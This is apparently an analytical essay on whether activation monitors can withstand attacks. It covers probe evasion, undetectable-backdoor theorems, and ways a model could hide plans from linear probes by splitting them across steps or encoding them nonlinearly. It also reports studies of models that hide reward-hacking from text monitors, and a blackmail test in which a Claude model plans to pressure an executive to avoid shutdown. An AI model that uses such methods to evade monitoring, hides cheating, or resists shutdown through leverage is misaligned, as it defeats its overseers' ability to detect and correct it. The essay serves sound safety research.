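Someone who attacks an image classifier only needs the network to be wrong. Once the altered image has pushed the activations toward "dog," the rest of the network can carry on as if the picture showed a dog. A user who wants help with a cyberattack needs to keep the monitor's score low while the model still understands the request and carries it out competently. Attacks in the image studies didn't have to preserve the network's competence in this way, and this difference favors the view that hardening can end the attack-defense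 cycle for monitors.

How much it helps depends on whether the two conditions conflict. If a probe reads only one of many directions that carry the relevant information, an attacker may be able to satisfy both conditions easily.

A theoretical result suggests that a monitor inside the model has an advantage here. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that examine prompts from outside the model. Their proof hides harmful instructions in time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. It shows that a model can exist that has enough time to solve the puzzles and follow the instructions, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

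A monitor that reads the model's activations doesn't have to solve the puzzle separately, because the model has already solved it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, and they don't prove that a monitor inside the model would succeed. Still, the image detectors that read activations lacked this advantage. The attack had fooled the network they were attached to, so the network had not computed the right answer for them to use.

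### The network may change, and the monitor may be secret

The image attacks in the re-tests changed only the input, not the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can adjust 3,072 color values, each within a narrow range. When a developer includes a monitor's score in training, the training process can adjust billions of weights in ways that evade the monitor. Judged only by the number of adjustable values, this difference supports the pessimistic view that hardening won't end the cycle. Rando and colleagues likewise describe an attacker who can modify a model as strictly more powerful than one who can only modify its input.

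But the developer usually runs the training and can refit the monitor along the way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that models trained against continuously updated probes also became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), although the training included no jailbreaks. So changes to the network help whoever controls them, which is the developer when a company hosts the model. If the weights are public, a user can retrain the model or run it without any monitor.

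Hosting also lets the developer keep the monitor private. In the threat model of Aremu and colleagues, where the user never learns the monitor's verdict, the chance of evading the monitor on any one query doesn't rise with the number of queries. This somewhat favors the optimist, but attacks on one image detector often worked on a separately trained copy, so hiding the weights may not be enough. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. Most activation monitors have no such key, and keeping them private also prevents independent testing.

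A model trying to evade a monitor on its own activations may lack both the feedback and the skill to do so. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found some evidence that later, more capable models can be worse at controlling their own activations. The tests used harmless concepts such as bread, and the monitors were not hardened. The study also doesn't rule out that later models control their activations in subtler ways that its tests don't detect.

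A developer who stores activations can also choose a new monitor after seeing the inputs. In image research, a similar approach is called transduction: the defender receives the test images, without labels, before settling on a classifier. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses Tramèr's construction to combine transduction with the option to reject inputs. In theory, the combination can tolerate changes three times as large as transduction alone can, although the method may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result the paper cites. Acting later therefore helps the defender, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that their construction needs a limit on how far an attacker can change an input, so the threefold gain doesn't carry over to monitors.

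### Harm is harder to label than a picture

A CIFAR-10 picture either shows a frog or doesn't, but whether an answer about chemistry is harmful can depend on who asked, what else they know and whether the instructions would work. A probe trained on uncertain labels may learn to detect something other than harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that researchers have already found truth and deception probes that detect features that merely tend to accompany the property. One remedy is to train on pairs that differ as little as possible, such as a statement and its negation. These pairs are easy to write for simple facts but much harder to write for harm.

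In some cases nobody can supply the label. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. They also prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a model's outputs can be harmful by some standard even though no efficient filter can distinguish them from safe ones, including a filter that runs longer than the model. Reading activations may not solve this, because if neither the developer nor the model can identify a plan as harmful, the activations may contain no sign of harm for a probe to learn.

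This favors the pessimist, though less for some harms than for others. Deliberate deception seems a better target for a monitor than harmful consequences, because the model must at least treat what it says differently from what it represents as true. Harmful actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, are even easier to label.

### The case that the problem has become harder

In a February 2025 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defenses has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They fear that another decade of work could end without meaningful progress. They note that the field still hasn't solved robustness to small changes in images, which was meant to be a simplified version of the problem.

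The problem is hard to define because the harms are vague and attackers have no limits. It is also hard to solve, partly because attacks are hard to find. With images, an attacker or a developer doing adversarial training can follow the gradient. Text changes in whole words and the attack's goal is vague, so automated search is inefficient, and the best attacks at the time came from people. A developer therefore can't easily generate the worst cases to train on.

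Evaluation is also less reliable, because researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and an attack may fool both the judge and the defense, so that a successful attack is counted as a failure. In an extreme case, a defense that used the same judge to filter its answers would score as perfectly safe by definition. Many of the leading models also change without notice, so nobody can repeat the tests.

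Rando and colleagues also consider methods that look for signs of bad behavior in a model's activations. They reply that similar methods once seemed to detect altered images but later failed against new attacks. The pessimist already relies on this induction from past failures, so the reply adds no independent support.

The best reply is to accept most of this argument and narrow the task. Rando and colleagues recommend working on smaller, well-defined problems, and a developer can turn activation monitoring into one. The developer picks a harm with a checkable outcome, such as whether an agent sent a particular file, then fixes the false-positive rate and states what the attacker knows and can do. Such a test doesn't require a measure of distance between prompts or a general definition of harm. Rando and colleagues agree that researchers can often measure success directly for prompt injection,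 in which someone plants instructions in material an AI agent will read.

A weaker reply is that if worst-case attacks are hard to find, they are hard for attackers to find too. That difficulty didn't protect twelve recent language-model defenses, which researchers had bypassed by October 2025. A developer measuring robustness also has to know how close the attacks come to the worst case.

Under the narrower reply, a monitor that passes such a test can be trusted only for that harm and that kind of attacker. But the reply still answers the claim that progress can't be measured at all.

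### What remains of the induction

The warning about published results applies almost entirely to activation monitors too, since weak testing isn't specific to images. Testing too weakly is probably an easier mistake to make with monitors, because the attacks are harder to search for and the labels are less certain.

The forecast that an attacker with an exact copy of a fixed monitor will get past it also carries over, but with less certainty. The attacker can still search in private and has more freedom than any image attacker had. But the attacker must also keep the harmful behavior working, a constraint the image studies never tested.

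The claim that detection must be about as hard as robust classification doesn't carry over to activation monitors, because it assumes that attacks stay within a limited distance of the original input and that each input has one correct label. Without that claim, the slow rise of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't be used to estimate how robust a monitor can become. For a model that never receives the monitor's score, or a probe that the developer refits after training, any forecast has to come from evidence about monitors.

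## The case for: a harmful plan must be represented somewhere

An optimist can accept the record of earlier defenses and still expect activation monitors to do better, because a model has to work out a harmful plan before carrying it out.

The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that if a model is deceiving someone, its internal computations represent that fact somewhere. The team grants that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when someone asks whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when it won't get caught, or that invents plausible excuses for suspicious behavior, has to keep its story consistent across many situations. To do that, it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is hiding and of the fact that it is hiding it.

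The team also built a model to show how a monitor that only reads text can fail. It judged dangerous answers accurately, except that it always declared help with bioweapons safe when the help came from a copy of itself. A linear probe has no goals of its own, so it can't collude in this way.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A deliberate harmful act depends on some internal variable, such as a goal or a belief about whether anyone is watching.
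2. The model's activations carry that variable.
3. A monitor that a developer can afford to run can read it.
4. It stays readable under optimization pressure.
5. The monitor's designers can find the variable and check that they have found the right one.

"Goal" and "belief" here mean internal states that affect behavior the way a goal or a belief would, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious. If all five premises hold for some kind of harm, a model can evade the monitor only by giving up the plan, and hardening can end the cycle for that harm.

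### What information theory guarantees

Premise 2 comes closest to having a proof. It rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

Write V for the internal variable, Z for the activations and A for the action. The mutual information I(V; A) measures, in bits, how much the action reveals about the variable. It is zero if the two are unrelated. If V is a yes-or-no question with even odds and the action always gives away the answer, it is 1 bit. Now suppose that the action depends on the variable only through the activations, so that once you know Z, knowing V as well doesn't help you predict A. Then

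I(V; A) ≤ I(V; Z)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what the activations and the action together reveal about V:

I(V; Z) + I(V; A | Z) = I(V; A) + I(V; Z | A)

The second term on the left is the information the action gives about V once the activations are known, which is zero by assumption. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(V; Z) is at least as large as I(V; A).

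For example, suppose that in half of its tasks, a model believes someone is watching. It never does harm in those tasks, but does harm in 80% of the others. Its action then carries about 0.61 of a possible 1 bit of information on the belief, so its activations must carry at least that much.

In a language model, the assumption holds almost by construction. Each layer works from the output of the layer before, so the activations at one layer, taken across all tokens, determine the probabilities from which the next word is randomly sampled. But the inequality requires the activations at all tokens, because later layers also draw on earlier tokens, so it gives no guarantee for a monitor that reads only the last token.

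The theorem also guarantees only a minimum, equal to the information the action itself reveals. The last layer might carry those 0.61 bits because the model is about to write the harmful command, in which case the monitor detects nothing that an output filter wouldn't detect a moment later. The minimum is also tiny when harm is rare. If a model does harm once in a million tasks, whether its action is harmful carries at most about 0.00002 bits per task about anything.

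The theorem also doesn't favor activations over text. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text in its context, so by the same reasoning the text carries at least as much information about V as the activations do. Someone with a copy of the model and unlimited time could work out V from the text alone. The advantage of reading activations is that the model has already done this computation, as in the time-lock puzzles of Ball and colleagues. So the optimist needs a stronger version of premise 2, that the activations show the plan earlier or more clearly than the output does, and only experiments can support that.

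### Habits and divided plans

Premise 1 restricts the argument to deliberate acts, but some harm needs no plan at the moment of acting. A model that learned from careless code might write the same security hole into every login page out of habit. A probe could still detect whatever triggers the habit, but that would be something about login pages. A probe for deception would find nothing, because the model isn't deceiving anyone. A plan might also turn into a habit if training keeps rewarding it, so that the model eventually produces the steps without working them out each time.

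A plan can also stretch over many steps. Suppose an agent decides on Monday to steal a company's data and writes itself a list of ordinary-looking chores. On Friday, another copy of the agent, which has only the list, moves a backup folder to a new server. Friday's activations may contain only the chore. The data-processing inequality still applies to the whole week's activations, and Monday's contain the plan. A monitor that runs all the time has a chance of catching the plan on Monday, but one that checks only dangerous-looking actions does not. If a different company's model did the planning, the developer may never have the relevant activations.

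### Concepts that a model doesn't state

There is fairly good evidence that activations contain information a model keeps out of its text. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) that it was supposed to use in its thinking but never say. Some copies gave hints and others refused to talk about the word. Linear probes identified the word with nearly perfect accuracy.

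Bersia and Gaintseva point out that this result is weaker than it sounds, because activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize the copy rather than the word. Their other test, which avoids this problem, used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen model, and never on the secretive copies, named the exact word 93% of the time while the copies were giving hints. The hints themselves could have helped the oracle, but recovery stayed strong when the hint-giving copies wrote uninformative text. The oracle had more difficulty recovering the word from copies that refused.

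The models in this game had learned only to avoid saying a particular word, which is very different from hiding wrongdoing. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests a closer case. It used two programming environments, one with an honest solution and one where a model could earn the reward only by cheating. Training rewarded the models for completing the task and for written reasoning that a text monitor classified as harmless. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating. Linear probes on the activations during the reasoning still had high recall after the text monitor had failed.

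A model that learns to hide cheating from its text doesn't automatically hide it from its activations, which supports premises 2 and 3. It doesn't support premise 4, because the training put pressure on the text and didn't reward a low probe score. The study also found that cheating made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, so a probe fitted to one may work less well on the other.

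### Reading a belief about being tested

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so a developer would like to know when it has that suspicion. The suspicion is a real case of the variable in the example above, a belief about being watched.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this belief in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the other rebuilds the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

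The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

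Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings moved when the belief should. The readings were higher on evaluations than in real use. Pushing the activations toward or away from a direction associated with testing raised or lowered the readings on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the readings fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. These results are decent evidence that the method detects something related to the belief, but weak evidence of how often the belief is present. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model openly stated. The descriptions didn't mention a test even right beside the passages where the model said it suspected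 one.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they are right on general topics about 64% of the time, but on specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Producing them also takes a lot of compute, since each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run the method on every token while a model trains. The method therefore helps premise 3 only a little. An investigator can use it to examine a suspicious response, but a monitor that runs constantly would need something closer to a probe.

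### Whether planning has to pass through a bottleneck

Premises 3 and 4 would be easier to defend if planning had to pass through a small, shared set of representations. A monitor would then need to watch only that set, and a model couldn't avoid using those representations without losing the ability to plan. Some neuroscientists think the human brain has something similar, a "global workspace" that holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about and makes it available to the rest of the brain.

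Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a counterpart in Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their tool ranks every word in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say it, either now or later:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation, and J is the average effect, measured over a thousand prompts, that a small change at that layer has on the model's last layer, at the same token and later ones. W is the model's matrix for turning last-layer activations into words, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns it into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out the words a model is ready to output in general, even if it never outputs them in the case at hand.

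When the model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant," the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this redirected the answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A swap could also change a planned rhyme. Partway through a rhyming couplet, the model had already settled on "fight" as its last word. After a swap to "light," it ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight," so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

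The same tool provides the most direct evidence for premise 1. In another version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the tool ranked words such as "leverage," "threat" and "survival" high, along with "fake" and "fictional." When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" from the activations, the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Whether the model attempted blackmail therefore depended partly on a belief that the researchers could find in its activations and remove.

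But the workspace is only a partial bottleneck. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, though, and noticed an inserted French sentence. Removing the strongest workspace directions reduced performance on two-step reasoning to nearly zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Tasks that a model can do automatically don't seem to need the workspace.

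Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the workspace, and they suggest that a well-practiced misbehavior might not. They also have no way to predict which tasks will use it. The bottleneck is most likely to help catch harm that a model has to work out on the spot, as in the blackmail test, and least likely to help with habits. The model also relied much less on the workspace for math problems when it wrote out its steps, so an agent that writes out its plan may leave less of it in its activations and more in its text, where a different monitor would have to catch it.

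### Finding the right variable

Premise 5 runs into a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, and then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but the developers still need a way to get the model to report it.

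The obvious solution, training a probe on labeled examples, is limited by the people who supply the labels, because they can label only what they can judge. Suppose people look at 1,000 recordings, judge 950 correctly and miss skillful tampering in the other 50. A probe that detects whether someone tampered with the camera will match 950 of the labels, while one that detects whether a person would think so will match all 1,000. A capable model could well represent both, because predicting what people think is useful for predicting what they write. Training would then favor the wrong probe. Testing on new recordings wouldn't expose the mistake, since the same people would label those too.

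A deception probe can fail in the same way if it learns to detect what a person would consider deceptive, because it will then catch clumsy lies and miss convincing ones. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes more generally that we can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a system has and we lack.

Developers can get around this problem by planting a secret in a model, so that they know the truth without relying on anyone's judgment. Bersia and Gaintseva did this with a guessing game, and Anthropic did it by training a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked high in Gurnee and colleagues' readings of Anthropic's model, even on prompts unrelated to either, but never in a normal model. According to The Decoder, AI agents that investigated a similar model with a natural language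 autoencoder, but without the model's training data, found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents with other tools almost never did. These results are progress on checking monitors, but it is still uncertain whether secrets that a model acquires by itself look like planted ones.

Another approach is to train natural language autoencoders, which learn only to reconstruct activations, so nobody has to label what each activation means. But human-like guesses about what a model is thinking can still enter at the start of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable unless the model that describes activations first learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

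Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at naming that model's secret word. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on a copy with a different secret managed 71%, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret managed only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside these last oracles, but they didn't report it. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore a word that is present in every training example because it never helps to answer any particular question. Refitting a monitor to the latest version of a model is a natural way to harden the monitor, but this result suggests that refitting could make some monitors miss whatever is always present in the model's activations. The oracles often still read other secrets well, so a test with a different planted secret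 could miss the fault.

The best way to defend premise 5 is probably to weaken it. In the summary of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that developers would be most of the way to deploying powerful AI safely if they could get at a model's knowledge in just the easy cases, where hardly anyone would dispute what the model knows or how to put it into words. The easy cases seem to include whether an agent knows that it is sending a private file to a stranger, but not whether it knows that its business plan will hurt people in ten years.

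### Whether the signs survive pressure

None of these experiments rewarded a model for keeping an activation monitor's score low. Together they give good support to premise 2 and to premise 3 in the settings tested, and partial support to premises 1 and 5. They barely test premise 4, the one on which optimists and pessimists disagree most.

The FAR.AI team offers two reasons to believe it, at least for ordinary training. First, internal representations appear to be "load-bearing." A model has difficulty learning entirely new ones late in training, and suppressing existing ones tends to make it less capable. Second, ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. This second reason no longer applies once a developer adds the probe's score to the training objective or a user searches for inputs that lower that score.

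Two-step reasoning collapses without the workspace, which fits the first reason well. But a model can evade a probe without losing the representation, by changing only the part that the probe reads, which may not be the part the model uses to reason. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken intermediate ideas, such as the country in a question about its capital, and split each probe into a part inside the workspace and a remainder. The workspace part made up only about 10 to 15% of the probe, measured by variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the workspace from changing in response.

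An ordinary probe learns whatever separates the labeled examples, so it may rely mostly on features the model doesn't use to plan. Training could then change those features without harming the model's ability to plan. If this is right, the argument that a harmful plan must be represented somewhere applies only to monitors that read the representations the model uses, and a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that it reads them.

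Some evidence suggests that models can't easily clear a thought from their activations on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the workspace more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. But those models hadn't been trained to suppress thoughts and got no feedback on how well they were doing. The FAR.AI team would like to use lie detectors in training as well as monitoring, which would require the detectors to withstand optimization pressure, and it concedes that "the research is not there yet."

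## Whether what is represented can always be read

A model's activations can contain a plan that no monitor a developer could afford is able to read. A monitor can also read information the model never uses. The optimist's argument therefore needs evidence on three separate points: whether the information is present, whether a monitor of a given capability can extract it, and whether the model uses it.

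Brain research has the same problem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe how neuroscientists train linear decoders on brain activity, much as developers train probes on activations. When someone looks at a photograph of a cat or a dog, the retina's response contains all the information the brain will get from the photograph about which animal it shows. But no weighted sum of the retina's responses can separate cats from dogs in general. Later stages of the visual system transform these responses until a single neuron could tell the two apart by adding up its inputs. Neuroscientists sometimes call information in this form "explicit." A decoder that works shows that the information is present in a form it can use, but when a decoder fails, the information may be either missing or present in another form.

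A working decoder can also be misleading. If researchers train one on one picture of a cat and one of a dog, it will work even on retinal responses, because any two pictures produce different responses. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, they have to test the decoder on pictures of other cats and dogs.

A working decoder also doesn't show that anything downstream uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from brains and artificial networks. Decoders can read an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorize it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much the property matters for the model's behavior. To find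 out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the later computation changes too, as it did when changing "spider" to "ant" reduced the number of legs from 8 to 6.

A probe's weights also don't reliably show which activations carry information about a variable. If one activation is the variable plus noise, and a second is the same noise alone, the best linear probe subtracts the second from the first. It therefore gives a large weight to an activation that contains no information about the variable.

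### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information measures only whether information is present. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

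Their alternative takes the reader into account. Let v be the variable, Z the activations and R the set of readers that someone is able to run, for example all linear probes. Each reader gives a probability for every possible value of v, and its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. A reader that gives the true value 50% has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that gives it 90% has a surprise of about 0.15 bits. Then

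H_R(v) = the lowest average surprise of any reader in R that ignores Z

H_R(v | Z) = the lowest average surprise of any reader in R that may use Z

I_R(Z → v) = H_R(v) − H_R(v | Z)

The last quantity is the usable information. Xu and colleagues call it V-information because they write V for the set of readers, which is R here. If v is a yes-or-no question with even odds and the best linear probe always assigns 90% probability to the true answer, linear probes can use about 0.85 of the 1 bit. If R contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

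Developers can also estimate usable information from a limited number of examples, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate when there are thousands of activations. The error in the estimate grows with the flexibility of the readers in R. The estimate also applies only to those readers. If linear probes can use almost none of the information in a layer, a different kind of reader might still be able to use all of it.

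The two measures also respond differently to processing. By the data-processing inequality, decrypting a message can't increase its mutual information with the opponent's plans, but it can raise the usable information from almost none to almost all of it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing only makes existing information easier to use. A network's layers can do this for a plan, which helps the monitor, but they can also make the plan harder to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a great deal of information but leave very little that a limited reader can use.

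### A bit that linear probes can't read

Parity is the simplest case. Take two random bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let v be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| a | b | v | a + b | a + b − 2ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Knowing only a or only b gives no information about v, because the other bit is still equally likely to match the known one or not. Together the two bits determine v, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it.

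A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b plus a constant. Its AUROC comes from comparing the score of each case where v is 1 with the score of each case where v is 0. The four differences are w₁, w₂, −w₁ and −w₂. For any weights, each correct comparison is matched by an incorrect one with the same margin, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe with a sigmoid output can do no better than answer 50% every time, so the usable information is zero.

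If the probe also receives the product ab as an input, it can compute a + b − 2ab. This score equals v in all four cases, so the AUROC rises to 1.0. The activations a and b haven't changed, so the improvement comes from the added multiplication.

The failure is slightly less severe than an AUROC of 0.5 suggests. The score a − b is positive only when a is 1 and b is 0, so a threshold just above zero catches half of the cases where v is 1, with no false alarms. This fraction shrinks quickly as the number of bits grows. If v is 1 when an odd number of 20 bits are on, every linear score still has an AUROC of 0.5, but a threshold that raises no false alarms can catch only one of the 524,288 combinations where v is 1. A program that counts the bits could compute v, but its designer would have to know which 20 of the model's many thousands of activations to count.

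In a toy network trained against a linear probe in 2026, a variable the network needed was nearly unreadable to a linear probe at one layer (AUROC 0.62) but readable again in later layers.

### Whether information becomes readable where the network uses it

An optimist can reply that this kind of hiding is temporary, because v should become readable by the point where the network uses it. If the network acts on v, some later part has to take v as input, and the parts are simple. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result.

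The reply is correct, but only for a monitor that does much more than most probes do. The monitor has to cover every layer, because a network can compute v in one layer, use it in the next and then overwrite it. It also has to combine information across tokens. The bit a might be stored at one token and b at another until attention, which moves information between tokens, brings them together. A probe that scores each token separately would find nothing at either one.

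The monitor also has to be as powerful as the network's next step, which is nonlinear. Suppose the next layer computes an output from a, b and a third number. Then v may never exist as a separate quantity between layers. A linear probe on the activations before that layer can't read v, and one on the activations after it may detect only the effect of v, perhaps too late to be useful.

A separate reader as large as a layer, for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, would take about as much compute as running the model a second time, and probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. A developer can use less by putting a linear probe on the neurons inside each layer as well as on the activations that pass between layers. The network already computes those neurons' values, so the probe can use the layer's nonlinear step without repeating it. This would be enough to read the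 parity of two bits if one of those neurons computes their product.

A harder problem is that no step in a network's computation has to isolate anything that a person would label "this is the harmful case." Each step only has to give the next one inputs that lead to the right output. Nobody knows to what extent trained networks could hide information this way, but cryptographers have worked out how bad the worst case can be.

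### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on everything else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell advice on how to alter an application slightly so that the model always approves it. The bank can test the model on ordinary applications, but these almost never contain the trigger.

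They prove two main theorems. One assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, then for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored model that the bank can't expose by querying it. No efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

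The other theorem covers the case where the bank has all the weights and the training data. It applies to one learning method, which produces a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. For that method, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

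This makes it harder to certify a finished model by examining it. Even if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, there could be a backdoored version that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, yet that has an adversarial example near every input.

Two later papers extend the result to deep networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. If such obfuscation is possible and one-way functions exist, someone can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even with full access to the weights. This holds for any training procedure, provided that the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished network before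 releasing it. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies might want to do this to protect their trade secrets, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the limit on the inspector's computing power. Its result applies to networks whose first layer has fixed random weights and compresses n input numbers into m, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. Under these conditions, no algorithm, however slow, can tell a backdoored network from an honest one with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this bound is about 0.1.

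The backdoor in this theorem lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs that are nearly as good. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 offers no such guarantee, and that someone without the key can find better pairs than its owner can.

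None of the theorems about full access to the weights covers a network trained normally and released without obfuscation. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a proof for such networks would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which is still an open problem.

### Watching a model at the moment it acts

All of these theorems are about inspecting a model in advance. The inspector has the model but not the trigger, and has to decide whether a trigger exists among a vast number of possible inputs. An activation monitor has an easier task, because when the model misbehaves, the monitor has the input that caused the misbehavior and every activation that input produced.

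In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The players use functions from some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function outputs 0 or 1 for every string of n bits.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
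2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender also gets a complete description of the function and random examples of its answers, and has to say which of the two cases it is.

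The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could pick an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. In either case, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was.

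### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on two numbers have a VC dimension of 3 because they can produce all eight labelings of three points that don't lie on one line, but can't produce all sixteen labelings of any four points. For the four points in the table above, parity is one of the labelings they can't produce.

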